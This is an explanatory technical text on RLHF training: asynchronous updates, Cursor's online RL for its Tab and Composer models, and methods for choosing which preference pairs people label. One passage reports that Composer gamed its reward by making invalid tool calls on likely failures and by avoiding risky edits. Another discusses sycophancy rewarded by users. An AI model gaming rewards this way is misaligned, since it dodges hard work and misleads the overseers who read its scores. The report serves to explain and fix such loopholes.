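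Staleness depends on the size of updates as well as their number, because larger updates move the policy further. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In their experiments, which used automatically checked answers, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the interval. A developer who doubles the interval should therefore halve the learning rate. Above the limit, a run can improve for some time and then suddenly collapse, so early progress doesn't prove that the settings are safe.

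Corrections for old outputs can extend the limit. Training algorithms often give more weight to an output if the current policy is more likely to produce it than the older policy was. When the two policies differ a lot, a few outputs get huge weights and dominate the update. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the learning rate whenever this happened and adjusted the baseline they measured rewards against. Training then remained stable with outputs 128 updates old.

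### Cursor's updates within a day

Cursor, a code editor, has so many users that it can collect feedback and update its model several times a day without paying labellers. The feedback is indirect because users are there to write code and never directly judge which output is better. The figures below come from the company's own posts about its products.

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) describes training Tab, a model that suggests the user's next change to the code. Tab runs whenever a user types or moves the cursor, and handles more than 400 million requests a day. The user accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model also has to learn when to suggest nothing.

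In a simplified version of the method, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, then

expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75 · p − 0.25 · (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The best policy therefore makes a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. To move the threshold to 40%, the company would use rewards of 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on possible jumps to other parts of the code.

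Cursor trains Tab directly on these rewards, without a reward model. The calculation for each update is exact only for suggestions from the current policy, so after an update the company has to release the new version and collect new reactions. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, about 33 million arrive in two hours, though many lead to no suggestion.

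The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. In that case, almost all of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. The comparison is with the previous model, so it doesn't show whether updating every two hours worked better than weekly updates would have.

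Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands. The company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards and updates the model. It then runs a set of tests and releases the new version if nothing has become significantly worse. One cycle takes about five hours. In a test that compared versions on real users, the company reported these changes:

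| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edits that stay in the code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

The improvements are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Composer also learned to game its reward in two ways. First, the company had been discarding examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as the program that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward. The company fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

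The other loophole was that part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. The company noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward.

Both loopholes work like Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing. When an attempt is likely to fail, a policy does better by choosing any action that scores 0. Tab is meant to behave this way, because showing nothing is often best for the user, but a coding agent that avoids difficult tasks is much less useful. A developer who trains on user reactions should therefore look for every action that goes unscored and decide whether the model should take it.

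Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are involved, because they complain when the work isn't done. This is plausible for broken code, but complaints offer less protection when users can't see the fault or when they like the behaviour.

### When fast loops go wrong

A short cycle gives each update less data, so noise affects it more. Even with feedback on the current version, Jackson and colleagues needed large batches to see progress. Suppose 10% of Composer's answers had received a dissatisfied reply. A relative fall of 3.13% would bring this to 9.69%, and Cursor would need about 73,000 answers from each version for the difference to be twice its standard error. Cursor can collect that many, but a team with 4,400 labels a week can't base decisions on such small differences.

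A loop also can't run faster than people react. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect that to change as agents take on longer tasks and users return only every few hours. Users would then be reacting to finished pieces of work, so their reactions should be clearer, but there would be fewer of them.

Labels from different rounds may not be comparable, because buyers often revise the instructions during the first weeks and labellers adjust to what they see. In an early version of their work, Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers for scores from 1 to 10, and the scores drifted as the policy changed. Their quality checks also weakened as the policy moved away from the starting model, because the test questions used the starting model's outputs and became easier to tell apart from the real questions.

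Changing standards are a problem for pooling old and new labels. The experiments that favoured pooling used a simulated labeller with fixed preferences, so they don't show what happens when the instructions change. As with ratings, a developer can check for a change in standards by having people relabel a few hundred old pairs. If labellers normally agree 73% of the time, as they did for InstructGPT, but the new labels match the old ones only 60% of the time, the standard has probably changed, and the old labels may do more harm than good.

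Users can also reward flattery. Sycophancy includes flattering people and agreeing with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. Lambert lists it among the biases in preference data that instructions to labellers often fail to address. One proposed remedy is to have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. This can't be done with feedback from a product's users, because the person who wrote the prompt is also the one who reacts to the answer.

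Paid labellers have similar weaknesses. Bai and colleagues told theirs that lying isn't helpful, yet the labellers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. With weekly rounds, a developer has time to read a sample of the preferred answers before training on them. With rounds every few hours, the developer has to rely on automatic checks, which will miss flattery unless one of them tests for it.

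## Choosing which outputs people should judge

A policy can generate hundreds of answers in the time a person takes to compare two. Developers usually pick outputs for labelling at random. Active selection instead uses a rule that estimates how much each label would help. Researchers have proposed several rules with different definitions of "help", so two rules can favour opposite kinds of pairs from the same set of outputs.

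### Prompts and pairs

Active selection involves choosing which prompts to use and which outputs to compare for each prompt. Choosing outputs takes more computation than choosing prompts because the policy must first generate candidate answers, but it can distinguish useful comparisons from useless ones on the same prompt.

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, drew prompts at random and chose only which answers to compare. They had Gemini Nano, a small Google language model, write 100 answers to each prompt, then used a rule to pick one of the 4,950 possible pairs. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, worked from a fixed pool of about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People had already labelled them all, and the researchers hid each label until their rule selected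 the pair. This gives real human choices at no extra cost, but the pool can't contain outputs of a policy that is still in training.

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, made both decisions in turn. For Reddit summaries, each round went as follows:

1. Draw 8,192 prompts at random and have the current policy write eight answers to each.
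2. Keep the 2,048 prompts with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's answers are, and generate a pair of answers for each.
3. Rank the pairs by a second rule and obtain labels for the top 128.
4. Retrain from the starting model on all the labels so far.

The policy therefore wrote about 540 answers for every label. The entropy in step 2 is

H(x) = −average of log π(y|x) over the sampled answers y

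Entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many answers. Muldrew and colleagues note that entropy doesn't measure how well the policy reflects people's preferences. A request for a poem would score high even if the policy already wrote only poems that people like. Longer answers also tend to score higher, because the log-probability is a sum over tokens. Adding the entropy step brought no consistent benefit, so they recommend using only the second rule.

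### Two kinds of uncertainty

A reward model's prediction offers a more direct guide. If p is the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B, the simplest rule picks the pairs with the highest entropy of the prediction:

H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

A reward model's prediction about which of two outputs a person will prefer is most uncertain when the predicted probability, p, is 0.5. The model can predict 0.5 because people are evenly split or because it was trained on too few labels to predict which output they prefer, and another label is useful only in the second case.

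An ensemble can separate the two. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels, starting each from different random weights. Where the labels settle the matter, the models should agree, and elsewhere they are free to differ. Suppose four reward models make these predictions for three pairs:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that people prefer A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.92, 0.97 |
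| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.935 |
| Entropy of the mean (nats) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.24 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0007 |
| Information gain (nats) | 0 | 0.28 | 0.006 |

A nat is a unit of information equal to 1.44 bits. Entropy of the mean can't tell pairs 1 and 2 apart. The last two rows can, and they come from these formulas, where p_m is the prediction of model m and p̄ is the mean:

variance = average of (p_m − p̄)²

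information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

The first term of the information gain is the total uncertainty about which answer the person will choose. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which of the four models was right. The difference is how much the developer can expect to learn from the label about which model is right. Researchers often call this rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

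Bayes' rule shows how a label changes the credibility of each model. Suppose all four models start at 25%. If the person chooses A in pair 2, the models' credibilities become 45%, 5%, 40% and 10%. Either choice in pair 1 leaves them all at 25%. In pair 3, choosing A changes them very little. Choosing B would change them a lot, but the ensemble's predicted chance of that is only 6.5%. The developer should therefore ask people about pair 2 and consider having a machine label pair 3.

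Pair 1 has aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many labels the developer buys, because people disagree. Disagreement between the models is a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too little data. Pair 2 has both kinds. The variance of a single label is p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.25 for either pair. In pair 2, half of this variance comes from disagreement between the models, and more labels could remove it. The other half would remain, because even the right model would be only 80% or 90% sure of the next person's choice.

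Much of the uncertainty in preference data is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness in the labels themselves. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between labellers at 60% to 75%. Dwaracherla and colleagues used a simulated labeller that gave the same answer twice only 62% of the time on average.

Some methods summarise epistemic uncertainty as a range instead of a list of predictions. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes reward models that output an upper and a lower bound for each reward. These can be converted into bounds on the chance that A beats B. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses such bounds to decide which answers to pair.

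### Ensembles at low cost

Training ten full reward models takes ten times as much computing as training one. To avoid this, Dwaracherla and colleagues passed each answer through Gemini Nano once, without changing the model's weights, and trained ten small networks on the model's internal representation of the answer. Each network had two layers of 128 units. They also penalised each network for moving away from its random starting weights, so that the networks would still differ where the labels provided no information. Melo and colleagues used a similar design, which let them work with a 140-billion-parameter language model on a single graphics processor.

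The spread of an ensemble's predictions isn't necessarily a good measure of how much it has left to learn, and testing one prediction at a time can't show whether it is. For pair 2, the ensemble's mean would get the same score as a single model that always predicts 0.5. But the single model gives a 50% chance that two people would make the same choice, while the ensemble gives 75%. The ensemble's figure is higher because each member predicts that most people will choose the same answer, even though the members differ on which one.

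Dwaracherla and colleagues checked their ensemble this way, by scoring its predictions for several labels jointly. Its loss on single labels was about the same as an ordinary reward model's, but its joint loss was much lower. This is an inexpensive check to run before paying for labels that an ensemble has selected.

### Fisher information

Classical statistics measures epistemic uncertainty without an ensemble. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer, such as its level of detail and its tone. Liu and colleagues show that fitting the Bradley-Terry model then amounts to logistic regression on z, the difference between the features of A and those of B. The Fisher information measures how much one label reveals about the weights:

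I = p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and 0.09 when one answer has a 90% chance of winning. The outer product z zᵀ is a matrix containing the product of every two entries of z. It shows which weights the label helps to estimate, so a pair that differs only in tone gives no information about the weight on detail.

Information from separate labels adds up to a matrix H. The variance of the estimated reward gap for a new pair is then roughly

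variance of the gap = zᵀ H⁻¹ z

Suppose people have labelled 80 evenly matched pairs that differ by one unit in detail, and 8 that differ by one unit in tone. H then has an entry of 80 × 0.25 = 20 for detail and 8 × 0.25 = 2 for tone. The standard error of the reward gap for a one-unit difference is 0.22 for detail and 0.71 for tone.

Two design criteria turn this into a selection rule. D-optimal design shrinks the volume of uncertainty about the weights. When adding one label at a time, this means choosing the pair with the highest p(1 − p) · zᵀ H⁻¹ z. An evenly matched pair that differs in detail scores 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. A pair that differs in tone and has a 90% predictable winner scores higher, at 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045, so D-optimal design selects it. G-optimal design reduces the largest variance left among all the pairs, and it would select the tone pair here too.

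When uncertainty is small, the D-optimal score is about twice the information gain, so the two rules rank pairs in nearly the same order. The practical difference is that the Fisher formula derives uncertainty from an assumed set of features, while an ensemble estimates it from how much its trained models disagree.

### A better reward model or a better policy

The rules so far aim for a reward model that is accurate everywhere. But the developer needs a policy that gives good answers, and some of the reward model's errors have no effect on that. In this example, four reward models score three answers to the same prompt:

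| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| B | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| C | −1.0 | 1.0 | −3.0 | 0.0 |

All four models rank C last, but their estimates of how bad it is differ. The variance of the predicted preference is therefore highest for B against C, at 0.011, and only 0.003 for A against B. A rule based on disagreement would select B against C, so the labeler would be paid to help determine how bad C is, when it is still unclear whether A or B is best.

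Dwaracherla and colleagues call their version of the disagreement rule infomax. They compared it with double Thompson sampling, which works like this:

1. The language model writes N answers to a prompt.
2. Pick one reward model from the ensemble at random and take the answer it scores highest.
3. Pick another at random and take its highest-scoring answer. If this is the same answer, try again, up to 30 times.
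4. If the two answers still match, draw the second one at random.

In the table, the first three models score A highest and the fourth scores B highest, so this procedure almost always compares A with B. It leaves C out because no model scores it highest.

Infomax did very well in the early batches but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information even when that didn't help to find good answers. They also tested Boltzmann exploration, which uses a single reward model and draws answers with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the answer's reward score and a lower τ favours high scores more strongly. Of the rules they tried that don't use uncertainty estimates, this was the best, but double Thompson sampling clearly beat it. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to match what random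 pairs achieved with 30,000.

One prompt shows how the estimates changed. The simulated labeller preferred one answer to the other 57.5% of the time. The ensemble's mean prediction sometimes favoured the wrong answer, but its range of uncertainty still included the right one, and later labels corrected the mistake. With Boltzmann exploration, the single reward model ended up favouring the wrong answer.

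The experiment suited double Thompson sampling in that only the ranking of the top answers mattered. Dwaracherla and colleagues never trained the language model, and their final system wrote 100 answers and returned the one with the highest reward. A policy in training also learns from scores on ordinary answers. Even so, double Thompson sampling tends to find the most damaging errors, because at least one reward model is likely to rank an overrated answer first. It has more trouble with good answers that every reward model underrates, because it will rarely select them for people to judge.

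### The case against classical design

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, criticise D- and G-optimal design for a different reason. A comparison has only two possible results, so what matters is the sign of the reward gap. Classical designs look at how wide the confidence interval for the gap is and ignore where it lies. Three more pairs show the problem:

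| Pair | Estimated reward gap | Interval half-width | Interval | Half-width minus size of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.15 | −0.05 to 0.25 | 0.05 |

Classical design picks pair 4, which has the widest interval. But the whole interval is above zero, so the developer already knows which answer is better. Another common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap. That is pair 6, where little uncertainty is left. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the largest

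remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated reward gap|

This is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. It is largest for pair 5.

They give an example where the difference is large. Each of d pairs depends on a separate feature, and the reward gap is 1 for every pair except the last, where it is a small number ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal rule needs about d/ε² labels to get the sign of every gap right, because it keeps dividing labels almost evenly among the pairs. The greedy rule needs only about d + 1/ε², because it stops selecting a pair once the sign of its gap is clear. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

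On Anthropic's public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers, the greedy rule produced more accurate reward models than five other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up, so the greedy rule seems to combine their advantages. The greedy rule also did best on average when the reward models picked the best of eight answers, but its lead over D-optimal design was smaller and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

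The argument is convincing if the goal is to rank every pair correctly, which is what Zhao and Jun want from a reward model. They object to judging a reward model only by whether it finds the best answer, because it could still misrank all the others. But ranking every pair correctly takes many labels when answers are nearly tied. A pair whose rewards differ by 0.1 needs about 100 times as many labels as a pair whose rewards differ by 1, although misranking it loses only a tenth as much reward. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy.

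The greedy rule's intervals are only approximate. The theorem behind them holds only when the choice of pairs doesn't depend on earlier answers, but active selection uses those answers to choose pairs. Zhao and Jun's other algorithm, which has a general guarantee, avoids this problem by collecting a second set of labels for all the pairs it selected, which the greedy rule doesn't do.

### Muldrew's rule and confident mistakes

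The rule that Muldrew and colleagues use to rank pairs points the other way. It relies on DPO's implied reward:

r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

They select the pairs with the largest |r̂(x, A) − r̂(x, B)|, where the policy's implied preference is most confident. Their hope is that some of these will be confidently wrong. DPO multiplies each pair's effect on the policy by

weight = sigmoid(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen))

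With a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the policy had the order wrong and 0.05 if it had it right. A pair with a gap of 0 always has a weight of 0.5, so a gap of 3 gives a higher average weight only if the policy is wrong more than half the time. A well-calibrated policy would be wrong about 5% of the time at that gap, and the average weight would be only 0.09. This weakens the argument from weights, though a few large corrections may still be worth more than many small ones.

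With GPT-4 as the labeller, Muldrew and colleagues found that the policy was confidently wrong about many of the pairs their rule selected. They expect the rule to help most early in training, when the policy's implied preferences are often wrong, but it can't help in the first round, because π equals π_ref and every gap is zero. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares the two-stage version of the rule with random selection on newer models.

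A developer choosing between pairs with large and small gaps can check how often the policy's confident predictions are wrong. If the policy predicts a 95% chance that people will prefer one answer, and people do prefer it in 95% of such pairs, then pairs with large gaps are a poor use of labels.

### Optimism bonuses

Selection rules can only pick from the outputs the policy generates, so they miss good answers that it almost never produces. Optimism bonuses address this by training the policy to generate more unfamiliar outputs for people to judge.

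Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary sampling can fail even in a problem with only two possible outputs. If the starting model rarely produces the better one, online DPO can remain well short of the best policy for up to

½ · exp(1 / (8β)) rounds

where β is the weight of the KL penalty. This comes to about 260 rounds for a β of 0.02 and 134,000 for a β of 0.01. The result applies to an unfavourable starting model that they constructed, but it explains why fresh outputs may not be enough when the policy has to move far from its start.

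Their method, XPO, adds one term to the DPO loss:

XPO loss = sum of DPO losses + α · sum of log π(ỹ|x)

Here ỹ is an output that the starting model wrote for an earlier comparison, and α sets the size of the bonus. Reducing the new term shifts probability from the starting model's outputs to other outputs. The DPO part counteracts this shift where labels show that the starting model's outputs are good.

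This is optimism because DPO treats an output's change in probability as its reward relative to the best the policy can achieve on that prompt, so lowering the probability of ordinary outputs amounts to assuming that better ones exist. The policy finds the better outputs if they do exist; otherwise, people reject the new outputs, and their labels correct the assumption. However, the bonus doesn't control which outputs become more likely, so some labels may go to outputs that are strange but no better.

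The number of labels XPO needs depends on the best dataset anyone could have collected, even if the starting model's outputs cover good answers poorly. But the bound on its shortfall contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of rewards. When R is 3, this factor is about 400, and because the number of labels grows with the square of the factor, the bound is useless for setting a budget. Xie and colleagues note that earlier guarantees for the Bradley-Terry model also contain exponential factors.

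The XPO bonus takes no account of how much past labels already reveal about an output. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add this in a method called DEPO. For each pair they compute an uncertainty radius:

b = γ · √(zᵀ V⁻¹ z), where V = λI + the sum of z zᵀ over past comparisons

This resembles the standard error from the Fisher formula, without the factor p(1 − p). The constants γ and λ set the scale and keep V invertible, and I is the identity matrix. The features are averages of the language model's internal states, compressed to 512 numbers. The objective that DEPO maximises then gains a bonus of

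α · sum of sigmoid(β · log[π(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x)] + b)

where y′ is one of the two outputs in each past comparison.

The slope of the sigmoid determines how strongly the bonus pushes an output's probability up. If training has made an output so rare that its β · log ratio is −3, the slope is 0.045 without b. With a b of 2 it is 0.20, more than four times as steep. For an output whose probability hasn't changed, the same b lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.10. The radius therefore mainly helps outputs that training made rare on little evidence, which is the problem DEPO is meant to solve.

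After three rounds of training, the methods scored as follows. POPO, an earlier method, uses DEPO's bonus without b. The chat results are for Llama-3-8B, and the programming results are for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | Win rate on prompts like those in training | LiveCodeBench, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 72.5% | 14.5 |
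| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 15.2 |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 15.0 |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 18.8 |

On AlpacaEval 2, DEPO gained 5.4 points over online DPO, or 4.0 without the radius. In programming, nearly all the gain came from adding the radius, and on the hardest problems the methods scored within a point of one another. A reward model labelled the chat answers and test programs labelled the code, so it isn't known how much human labelling the bonus would save.

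Too much optimism hurts performance. Doubling α from its best value lowered DEPO's win rate on a set of general prompts from 92.8% to 89.6%, below the 91.2% that online DPO achieved without a bonus.

The two papers also differ on which outputs to pair. Xie and colleagues pair an output of the current policy with one from the starting model, and prove that drawing both from the current policy can stop the method from exploring. In DEPO's experiments, pairing two outputs from the current policy gave a win rate of 92.5%, compared with 91.7% for pairing an output of the previous policy with one from the starting model. The starting model's outputs may have become too easy to beat. Xie and colleagues' proof also concerns cases where good outputs are very hard to find, which may not include ordinary chat tasks.

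### Keeping a batch varied

People label in batches, but most selection rules score each pair as if it were the only one. If ten pairs are near-copies of pair 2, each has an information gain of 0.28 nats, and all ten may rank at the top. Their scores add up to 2.8 nats, but identifying the right one of four models takes at most log 4 = 1.39 nats. After someone labels the first copy, the gain from the second falls to 0.15 nats.

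Melo and colleagues saw this in their pool, which had only about 14,000 different prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and on the Reddit summaries BALD did no better than random selection. Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a score for unfamiliar prompts:

score = information gain + c · e(x)

e(x) = log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour in the language model's feature space, so isolated prompts score higher. n(x) is the number of labelled or already selected prompts within a distance D(x)/2 of x, and ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. The constant c weights the two parts, and d is the number of features.

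BAL-PM selects one pair at a time and updates n(x) after each, which takes very little computation. It recomputes the information gain only after people have labelled the whole batch. For most of the training run, no prompt appeared twice in the same batch.

A developer can look for the same problem by counting distinct prompts in each batch. Rewordings of the same request still count as distinct, so it also helps to check whether the selected prompts are closer together in feature space than prompts in a random batch.

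### Noise, outliers and overconfidence

Rules based on the entropy of a prediction tend to select toss-ups such as pair 1, which leads to low agreement between labellers. If the selected pairs resemble pair 1, two labellers will agree about 50% of the time, but if they resemble pair 2, the ensemble predicts 75% agreement. Having a second person label 200 of the selected pairs would easily distinguish these cases, because the standard error is at most 3.5 points. Some drop in agreement is normal, since selection removes the easy pairs.

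Outliers cause trouble for rules that reward unfamiliarity. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imaginary agent that seeks novelty and ends up watching static. Melo and colleagues warn that BAL-PM could give high scores to nonsensical prompts scattered across the feature space. The Fisher formula has a similar weakness, because a garbled answer may have very unusual features and doubling the length of z quadruples zᵀ H⁻¹ z. The simplest check is to read the 50 highest-scoring pairs. If many contain broken text or prompts that no user would write, the developer should filter the pool before selecting pairs.

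An overconfident ensemble is harder to notice. Its members learn from the same labels and often from the same frozen language model, so they can agree on a wrong answer. Even if people actually prefer B in pair 3, the information gain is still only 0.006, so the pair will probably never reach a labeller. Poor uncertainty estimates may also explain why choosing by disagreement did worse than random choice on some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks. Melo and colleagues suspect the same problem in a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving, who selected language-model comparisons by ensemble disagreement and also reported no benefit.

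The labels that a rule selects can't reveal this kind of error, because the rule avoids the pairs where it occurs. Developers can detect it by spending perhaps a tenth of the labelling budget on random pairs. Suppose 200 of these resemble pair 3, with a mean prediction of 93.5% and little disagreement within the ensemble. If the predictions are accurate, people should choose the favoured answer about 187 times, give or take 3 or 4. If they choose it only 160 times, the ensemble is overconfident, and the developer should return to random selection until a better ensemble passes the same test.

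## Testing whether selected labels beat random ones

A selection rule is worth using only if it beats random pairs at the same number of labels, and two papers from 2026 report conflicting results on this. Asghari and colleagues matched the quality achieved with 200,000 offline labels using fewer than 20,000, partly by choosing which outputs to compare. *Random Is Hard to Beat* tested a different rule and found no reliable gain in win rate. Selection also made each training cycle 20 times slower. Both papers used labels from models, so neither measures how much selection would save with human labellers.

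### Four ways to spend 200,000 labels

Asghari and colleagues trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They used each prompt once and obtained one simulated choice for it. They compared four methods:

| Method | Who wrote the labelled outputs | Which pair gets the label | Pairs that train the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
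| Offline | The starting policy | A random pair | Random pairs of fresh outputs |
| Periodic | The policy from the last round | A random pair | Random pairs of fresh outputs |
| Online | The current policy | Two of 16 outputs, at random | The labelled pair, plus the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 |
| Online with selection | The current policy | The most disputed pair among 16 | The same as online |

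Comparing the last two rows is a fairly clean test of selection. The selection method also uses a slightly different reward model, with small networks on top of the language model instead of the single linear layer the other methods use, but those methods did no better when they used such a network too.

The online and offline policies differ in how their training pairs are chosen, as well as in when the labels are collected. The online policy trains on the best and worst of 16 outputs, while the offline policy trains on random pairs. The online methods also needed a fix to the training signal that the offline method doesn't use.

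### Why the online runs collapsed

For every pair of outputs, the policy's update raises or lowers the log-probability of the first output in proportion to

signal = p − 1/2

where p is the reward model's probability that people would prefer the first output to the second. The method uses each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7, the better output gets a signal of +0.2 and the worse one gets −0.2.

Online runs with this signal improved for a while and then got much worse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by going back to an earlier version of the policy or by lowering the learning rate, but both remedies gave a lower win rate than their own solution, which adds a small constant to every signal:

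signal = p − 1/2 + ε

They call ε an affirmative nudge. If ε were 0.05, a value chosen here for illustration, the signals in the example would become +0.25 and −0.15.

A plausible reason this works is that the original signals sum to zero. Like DPO's loss, they widen the gap between two outputs without controlling which other outputs gain probability. In these experiments, the policy generated its training outputs by choosing among its five most probable tokens at each step. Reinforcing all these outputs a little takes probability away from unlikely tokens, where it would do the most damage.

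A buyer who reads that online labels did badly in an experiment should check whether the training run collapsed. If it did, the result may reflect the training signal rather than the value of the labels.

### How the selection rule worked

The selection method used an ensemble of 100 reward models that share one language model. Each model computes a reward by adding the scores from two small networks. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the labels. The fixed networks make the models give different rewards to unfamiliar outputs, and training removes these differences where the labels are enough to determine the reward. Together, the small networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters.

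For each prompt, the policy generated 16 outputs, which form 120 pairs. The rule picked the pair with the highest variance in the members' predicted preferences.

One prompt asked whether a comment about getting water from vegetables was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a choice between those gives almost no information about what people want. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

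Random selection wastes many labels on prompts like this. Suppose 14 of the 16 outputs are some form of "positive" and two are "neutral". Only 28 of the 120 pairs contain both answers, so 77% of random labels would go to pairs of outputs with the same meaning.

This is the infomax rule, which did much worse than double Thompson sampling when Dwaracherla and colleagues tested both on a fixed language model. In the newer experiment, the policy improves and writes fewer poor answers, which may be why the same rule kept working. None of the four methods used double Thompson sampling, so we can't tell from this experiment which rule is better in this setting.

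### How much of the gain came from selection

The tenfold gain compares the offline method with the complete online method, so it combines the effects of going online and of selecting pairs. Label efficiencies multiply:

total gain = (offline labels / online labels) × (online labels / selected labels)

with all counts taken at the same win rate. If the plain online method needed 50,000 labels to match 200,000 offline ones, for example, going online would account for a factor of 4 and selection for a factor of 2.5.

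Asghari and colleagues plotted the four win rates as curves and did not report a separate factor for each step. A newsletter review, The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that periodic and plain online collection both helped but still fell short of the selection method. Selection therefore added a gain of its own, at least with this simulated labeller. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work on active selection at two- to fivefold, on a much narrower range of prompts.

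The reward model also mattered. When they updated the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, their best online run did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than their own online method.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected with their method would match a billion offline ones. They extended each method's fitted win-rate curve, w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b), whose constants differ between the methods. Two methods have the same win rate when

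(n_selected / a_selected)^b_selected = (n_offline / a_offline)^b_offline

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line, and the two pairs of label counts in the paper give its slope. The first pair is 20,000 and 200,000, and the second is a million and a billion:

b_selected / b_offline = log(1,000,000,000 / 200,000) / log(1,000,000 / 20,000) = log 5,000 / log 50 ≈ 2.2

This ratio is a calculation from rounded figures, not a number from the paper. It means that the projection depends on the selection method's win rate continuing to improve with an exponent more than twice as large as the offline one. If the gain at 20,000 labels is exactly tenfold, other ratios give the following results:

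| Ratio of exponents | Gain at a million labels |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 71 |
| 2.0 | 500 |
| 2.2 | about 1,000 |
| 2.5 | 3,500 |

The experiment had 200,000 training prompts. The projection extends the selection method's curve to five times that amount of data and the offline curve to 5,000 times, so a modest error in the fitted exponents could change the projected gain severalfold.

The formula also assumes that every method's win rate eventually approaches 100%. If offline training levels off first, no number of offline labels would be enough to match the selection method, and the efficiency ratio would be meaningless. If the selection method levels off, the gain could be much smaller than projected.

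The projection would mean a much smaller change in win rate. If the selection policy reaches a 75% win rate with 20,000 labels, the offline policy needs 200,000 to match it, and the offline exponent is 0.1, then with a million labels each the offline policy would reach 79% and the selection policy 89%.

Labelling and evaluating with the same simulator is a particular concern for selection, because a method that learns the simulator's preferences faster also learns its quirks faster. The tenfold figure is good evidence about learning from this simulator, but the thousandfold figure is a hypothesis that someone could test with more labels.

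### When random pairs did as well or better

*Random Is Hard to Beat* compared choosing pairs at random with Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which favours prompts with varied answers and pairs where the policy's implied preference is strongest. The researchers trained four models with between 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, using online DPO without training a separate reward model alongside the policy. Each run had 625 updates of 64 pairs and used each pair four times, so it probably needed about 10,000 labels.

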